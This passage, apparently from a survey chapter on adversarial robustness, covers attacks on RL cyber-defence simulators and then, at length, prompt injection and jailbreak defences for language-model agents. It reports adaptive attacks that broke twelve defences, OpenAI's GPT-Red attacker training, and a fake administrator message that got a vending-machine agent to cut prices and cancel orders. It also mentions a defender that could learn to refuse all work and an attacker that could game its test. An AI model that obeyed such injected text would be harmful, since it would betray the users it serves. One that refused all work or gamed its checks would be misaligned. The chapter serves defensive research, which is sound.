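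These losses do not measure exploitability, because a more aggressive attacker would harm even the best possible defender. Training new defenders against the new attackers would help separate the effect of the attackers' strength from that of KEEP's weaknesses. If the new defenders lost nearly as many points as KEEP, most of the fall would come from the attackers' strength.

PSRO is one way to train defenders against more than one attacker. *PoolFlip* (2025) applies it to a simplified security game and reports that its defenders can respond to a range of evolving attackers. Full network simulations are harder because a defender may act on any set of machines at once. With 20 machines, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets at each step. *CyGym* deals with this by estimating the value of different choices and improving the most promising ones one part at a time.

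### What the simulator's score measures

Part of a Challenge 4 score has little to do with stopping attacks. The simulator deducts one point every time a defender orders a restore, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's instructions. Rice and colleagues found that this penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's loss against the original attacker. About 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert come from how often each orders restores.

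A restore takes several steps, and the simulator silently discards any new order to an agent that is still busy, but it still deducts the point for a restore. The observations described in the instructions do not include whether an agent is busy, although both reference defenders read this from the simulator. When Rice and colleagues switched off KEEP's check for busy agents, its score fell by almost 100 points, nearly all from penalties for restores that never happened. Someone who built a new defender from the instructions could lose points in the same way and wrongly conclude that its strategy was poor.

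Small differences in score may also be due to chance. The policies choose actions partly at random, and two identical copies of KEEP can differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 episodes. Only 4.65 points separated the first and second entries on the leaderboard. Training adds more variation. When Rice and colleagues repaired KEEP's training program and retrained KEEP three times, the average scores ranged from −190 to −317.

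The simulator also limits what an attacker can do. The scripted attacker has nine types of action, such as scanning a machine or gaining higher privileges on it. Changing their order and frequency led to six times the damage, but training within those nine actions could not produce a new zero-day or a way to attack the defending agent's own software. A defender that held against every attacker in the simulation could therefore still fail against a real one. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a defender whose responses were learned by reinforcement learning in a working network. Companies already automate some responses, but with fixed rules.

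### What a budget does not cover

A budget describes some attackers much better than others. On the wind farm, an error of up to 10 degrees is a plausible model of a faulty wind sensor. But a hacker who controls the data link could report any direction, so the robustness results would apply only if another check, such as an anomaly detector, forced the hacker to keep the errors within that limit to avoid an alarm.

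As with image classifiers, robustness to one kind of attack may not protect against another. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied an attacker that removes some of the agent's options instead of altering its observations or commands. A broken motor or a withdrawn software function could have the same effect. In the largest of several simplified poker games, an agent lost an average of 0.09 points per hand without an attack, 0.63 when options were removed at random and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which to remove. Part of the difference between the two attacks may come from how many decisions each affected. In a smaller game where both affected the same number of decisions, the agent lost 1.03 with random removal and 2.32 with the trained attacker.

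The timing of the removal mattered more than which option was removed. In a game on a small grid, an agent that could never move up found another route and scored as well as before. When the attacker chose which move to remove at each position, the agent's average score fell from 0.70 to −0.58. These games are small and the attacker had a great deal of control, but in poker the attacker still did substantial damage when it could see only public information.

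Agents that kept training under the attack did not recover. Adversarial training can teach an agent to ignore a false reading or compensate for a push, but it cannot restore a missing action. Kujur argues that training against a varied population does not solve this either. The designer would have to provide another way to do the same job, such as a second motor, and keep it out of the attacker's reach.

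## Prompt injection and jailbreak defences in language models

Language models also act as agents that may read a user's email, browse websites, edit files and run programs. Anyone who writes something the agent reads can include instructions to try to control what it does next. This is called prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden.

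### Why one stream of text is a weakness

Suppose a recipe website runs an assistant with instructions to discuss only food. A user who talks it into writing a poem about football has jailbroken it. Jailbreakers often want something more dangerous, such as help making a weapon.

Now suppose an honest user asks the assistant to compare recipes on three websites. The owner of one site has hidden a sentence in the page telling AI systems to recommend a certain brand of olive oil. If the assistant does so, the prompt injection has worked, and the user gets an advertisement instead of a fair comparison. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar real case, in which researchers hid requests for favourable reviews in their papers in case a language model reviewed them. The damage can be much worse if the assistant can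 delete files or send private data.

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the three web pages as one sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. Markers show where each part begins, but the same network processes the markers and everything between them. Only its training makes it treat the parts differently. Non-executable memory stops a processor from running anything stored as data, and language models have no equivalent. Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users ask agents to follow the steps in a manual or deal with the requests in their inbox.

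Developers instead train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text from a tool, such as a web search or an email program. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions a direct prompt injection, so it might call the football poem one. Prompt injection without "direct" here means an attack through third-party material.

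### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences were of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. A third, RPO, adds text meant to prevent jailbreaks.
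- Training defences adjust the model using examples of attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this for prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers for jailbreaks.
- Filters use a separate model to detect and block suspicious text. The study tested Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under examination, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably came from the injected text.

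The attackers repeatedly proposed a text, measured how close it came to working, and used the result to improve the next one. They did this in four ways. The first, a gradient method, is very effective against image classifiers but was unreliable here because words can't change by tiny amounts, and the team used it only against RPO. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. The third was a search method in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth was a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people took part.

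Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences for prompt injection, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded in every test against StruQ and Circuit Breakers.

The table shows results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that work with tools such as email and calendars. Each cell in the middle columns gives the success rate of a fixed attack, then the success rate of the search. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the two agents completed.

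| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 74% and 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 75% and 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 73% and 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 39% and 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 39% and 54% |
| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 72% and 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 59% and 61% |
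| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 58% and 66% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack without any defence, so testing a new defence on that model with the same attack would have shown perfect protection even if the defence did nothing. Similarly, the 1% attack success rate for Spotlighting comes from combining it with MetaSecAlign, which alone had already reduced the fixed attack's success rate to 5%. With Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the rate only from 30% to 28%.

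Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That may be too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With about 80 test cases, chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The team expects a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

The training defences seem to have failed for the same reason as image classifiers trained on one-step attacks. The models were trained on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance, so they did not learn to resist an attacker who adapted to them.

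Keeping MELON's design secret gave it limited protection. With the model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. With a full description, the search found injections that took effect only while the model handled the user's real request and stayed inactive during the check, and its success rate rose to 95%.

### What filters cost

PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. An agent may read many texts in the course of one task, so even rare false alarms add up. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless texts and a task involves 20 of them, the chance of at least one interruption is

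$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

or about a third. The operator could set a looser threshold, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that much of PIGuard's resistance would remain. Many successful injections looked like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop real ones.

The team still considers filters useful because they block unsophisticated attacks with little effort. That may be enough for spam, but it is a weaker argument for using filters to protect an agent that can transfer money.

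### People, search and the size of the budget

The competition and the search attack had 29 cases in common, each a combination of task, model and defence. People broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours people, because a case counted as broken if any of up to about 500 participants succeeded, while the search had a single run. Of the three people who tried every case, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

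Defenders can object that these attackers had unrealistically many attempts and unrealistically detailed feedback. The search could make hundreds of attempts and received the filters' confidence scores, and the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. In contrast, someone who plants text on a web page may never learn whether an agent read it.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Their results also weaken the objection, because successful searches seldom used the whole budget. The median number of queries against Gemini was 13 without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Anyone who subscribes to the same product could make that many attempts in private.

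The objection is stronger for a company's private system, which outsiders can't copy or query. It also shows why a defence should be described together with its threat model. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on one recent defence, does this by claiming robustness only to static attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack, which in most cases never had a success to learn from. The paper does not treat this as evidence for the defence, because an attacker that fails to learn reveals little about what a better one could do.

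### Training an attacker against many defenders

OpenAI has tried to meet this problem by building the strongest attacker it can and using it during training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier use of reinforcement learning to find and fix weaknesses in the company's browser agent. In July 2026 OpenAI presented a much larger effort, a model called GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how the attacker trained together with a population of defenders:

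1. The system chooses a task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outsider.
2. The attacker edits one place that an outsider might control, such as a web page or the body of an email. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacker then gets no reward.
4. The system inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue with its task.
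5. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Both sides update their policies from the results.

A defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could learn to refuse all work, so the reward also depends on completing the task. Similarly, the checks on the attacker are meant to stop it from learning to win by changing parts of the test that no real attacker could reach.

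In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks and repeated them, because it had no incentive to look for others once a trick worked reliably. Wallace's team then used many defenders with different weaknesses, so the attacker did better by probing each one and adjusting its approach. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one did not always work on the rest. The adversaries in the nine rounds of KataGo training had faced only the latest network, and their attacks remained similar.

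Training both sides together also produced a more general attacker. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly all versions of the defender, while attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender used in their training. These comparisons come from smaller, controlled runs on tasks where a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, so they may not apply equally to injections through web pages.

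OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models. OpenAI does not say how much that was, but calls it the largest safety training run ever documented. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because it would be just as useful to criminals.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. In the twelve-defence study, people did better than the search. The two results may not conflict, because that study counted a case as broken if anyone succeeded, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe their figures as average success rates. Much of GPT-Red's lead also came from being able to test its drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote attacks without testing them, and much better when it could query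 the target.

GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The attack relied on a message that falsely appeared to come from an administrator.

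### OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. After this training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded in the same scenarios as before, when GPT-Red could test its drafts. In tests using other difficult attacks and tasks left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It also resisted every attack in a set written by people in 2025, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success.

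The last of these results is the least informative. The attacks come from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that no model resisted them all. Those people were responding to the models they were attacking, so replaying their attacks against GPT-5.6 is a static evaluation. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models also fail on fewer than 1% of the attacks.

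The sub-4% figure comes from a better test, because GPT-Red could adapt each attack to GPT-5.6. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. KataGo was in a similar position after each round of defence, until the adversary trained further. Wallace and colleagues do not report retraining GPT-Red against GPT-5.6.

To separate training from testing, the team ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This prevents GPT-5.6 from passing by memorising the test, but both halves come from the same attacker and may share a style. The team also left whole sets of tasks, and all agentic coding, out of training. These are harder tests of whether the training generalises, although GPT-Red still wrote the attacks.

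The 50% to 89% range is compatible with the much better figure from the attack exercise because the team deliberately chose hard cases for these tests. Some cases were also ambiguous or wrongly graded, so no model could have scored 100% on every test. The tests left out the extra safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so the attacks probably look more successful than they would be in practice. None of the percentages is the probability of a breach in real use, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out.

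OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often. This would differ from image classifiers, where adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

The gains may not extend to jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had trained less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the versions released for ChatGPT in August, finds that they resist jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI ran those tests at the lowest reasoning settings and regards the jailbreak results as provisional. In the same report, GPT-5.6 Sol has a perfect score on known prompt injections, but GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%, so that test can no longer show much improvement.

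### What outside researchers found

The strongest independent challenge comes from Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter language model to attack GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, two of the less robust versions. When they applied existing reinforcement learning methods directly, the attacker succeeded 0% of the time.

The attacker failed because it had nothing to learn from. These methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the ones that did better. If all of them fail, there is nothing to reinforce. For *K* attempts that each succeed with probability *s*, the chance of getting both a success and a failure is

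$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is about 0.08%, so the attacker almost never gets a useful comparison. With a 10% success rate per attempt, that chance rises to 57%.

Yin's team therefore trained the attacker on easier models first, beginning with GPT-5 Nano, then Luna, then Terra. Each model was weak enough for the attacker to succeed occasionally from the start. The final attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. When the team started with GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-5 Nano before moving to Luna, the success rate against Luna fell from 87.5% to 1.4%.

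A developer who had tried only the existing methods would have reported 0% for both models and correctly described the test as adaptive. *RAISED* did not count its own failed attack as evidence, and this result supports that decision.

The attacker had trained on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub. Its success rate against Terra was 58.3% on GitHub test tasks, 45.0% on everyday tasks and 31.7% on shopping, so its attacks transferred to new kinds of task but worked less often. A single attempt against Terra succeeded 18.3% of the time on average. If every attempt on every case had that chance independently, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 87% of the time. The actual rate over ten attempts was 45.0%, which means that some cases were easy to break and repeated attempts failed on others.

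The attacker trained on Terra also succeeded against six models it had never trained on. It succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6 Luna. Further training on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts against that model from 35.5% to 82.3%.

Anthropic's tests conflict with OpenAI's account of steady progress. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, in these tests, an attacker given 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of succeeding against Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, compared with 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 2.0% against Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and Opus 5 may have trained on attacks more like those in the test, but that would not explain why Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5. Sol may have learned to resist GPT-Red's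 kind of attack more than prompt injection in general.

The attacker's goal also affects the results. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares AgentDojo's usual fixed goals with goals close to the user's request, such as entering the wrong date for a meeting the user wants to arrange. Such actions look less out of place. With these goals, Sol's failure rate rose from 0.8% to 13.7% for one attempt and from 2.3% to 32.4% for three. Claude Opus 5's failure rate for three attempts rose from 1.5% to 7.5%.

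| Test of GPT-5.6 | Version | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, human attacks from 2025 | Not specified | 0% |
| OpenAI, GPT-Red testing its drafts | Not specified | Under 4% on average |
| *On Task, Off Track*, fixed goals | Sol | 0.8% in one attempt, 2.3% in three |
| *On Task, Off Track*, goals near the user's | Sol | 13.7% in one attempt, 32.4% in three |
| Anthropic | Sol | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
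| Yin and colleagues, trained on the target | Terra | 18.3% in one attempt, 45.0% within ten |
| Yin and colleagues, trained on the target | Luna | 69.6% in one attempt, 93.8% within ten |

The tests used different tasks, numbers of attempts and reasoning settings, so the rows don't give a precise ranking. But they suggest that OpenAI's lowest figures measure how well GPT-5.6 resists old attacks and GPT-Red, and that other attackers can do considerably better.

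Other companies' models have the same weakness. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of cases. When the attacker could revise them up to 64 times, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five.

Kurakin's team, at Google DeepMind, attacked four versions of Gemini and several open models with a swarm of AI agents that worked in teams, shared notes and could see the best attacks found so far. The agents tried to make the models take harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model could not resist simply by recognising that an action was dangerous. Even models that had seemed robust on public tests followed some of the injected instructions, and all of them were less resistant to more capable attacking agents. A developer who trains a model against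 this year's attackers may therefore have to repeat the work when better attacking models become available.

The balance of effort between attackers and defenders differs from that in the Go experiments, where finding a new attack took far more computing than learning to resist it. OpenAI ran a very large search for attacks itself, and attackers can then look for what it missed. Yin's small attacker needed only a good sequence of practice targets, and anyone could query all of them. But OpenAI has to cover every kind of task its models perform, so the two efforts are hard to compare directly.

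### Limiting what injected text can cause

Defences by design accept that a model may follow injected text and restrict what happens if it does. A well-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A second model reads the untrusted documents and extracts the information the plan needs. It cannot call any tools.
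3. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find tomorrow's meeting in the calendar and email its address to a colleague. The plan contains a calendar search and one email. If the calendar entry contains an instruction to delete files, the agent does not delete them, because the plan has no such step and the model reading the entry cannot add one. This protection does not depend on recognising the attack, so a better-worded injection does not help the attacker.

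Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their AgentDojo tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most scenarios. They suggest testing such systems on tasks where the agent's steps depend on what it reads. Kurakin and colleagues mention two related designs, FIDES and Conseca. FIDES also builds security into the agent's structure, while Conseca uses a language model to write the security rules for each task.

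According to Nasr and colleagues, such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness. An agent with a fixed plan cannot easily handle whatever requests are in an inbox, because the right steps depend on messages it has not yet read. It has the same difficulty repairing a program when each error message determines what to try next. The designer can let the agent revise its plan after reading something, but injected text can then influence the revision.

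A fixed plan also leaves the data open to manipulation. In the calendar example, an attacker who can edit the entry can still change the address the colleague receives. Control-flow integrity has the same limit in ordinary software, where attackers who cannot redirect a program may corrupt its data instead. Rules about the origin of data can help, for instance by requiring the user's approval before an email goes to an email address found in an untrusted document, but they cannot ensure that the meeting address in the calendar is correct.

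This limit matters because attacks that only change an answer are often the easiest. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 81% of the time when the goal was to change its answer and 29% when it was to change something in an application. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 41% and 8%. Design can prevent many of the more damaging actions, but accurate answers still depend on the model's resistance to attack and the user's judgement.

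Fixed plans and rules about data do little against jailbreaks, because the attacker writes the request that the plan is based on. The rules can still block certain tools for all users, but they cannot stop a model from writing harmful text in its reply, so developers still rely on training and filters for that.

An operator can get part of the benefit of a design like CaMeL by giving an agent fewer permissions. An agent that summarises web pages does not need access to email, and one that drafts messages can leave the sending to the user. Each approval takes time, though, and users who approve dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading what they approve.
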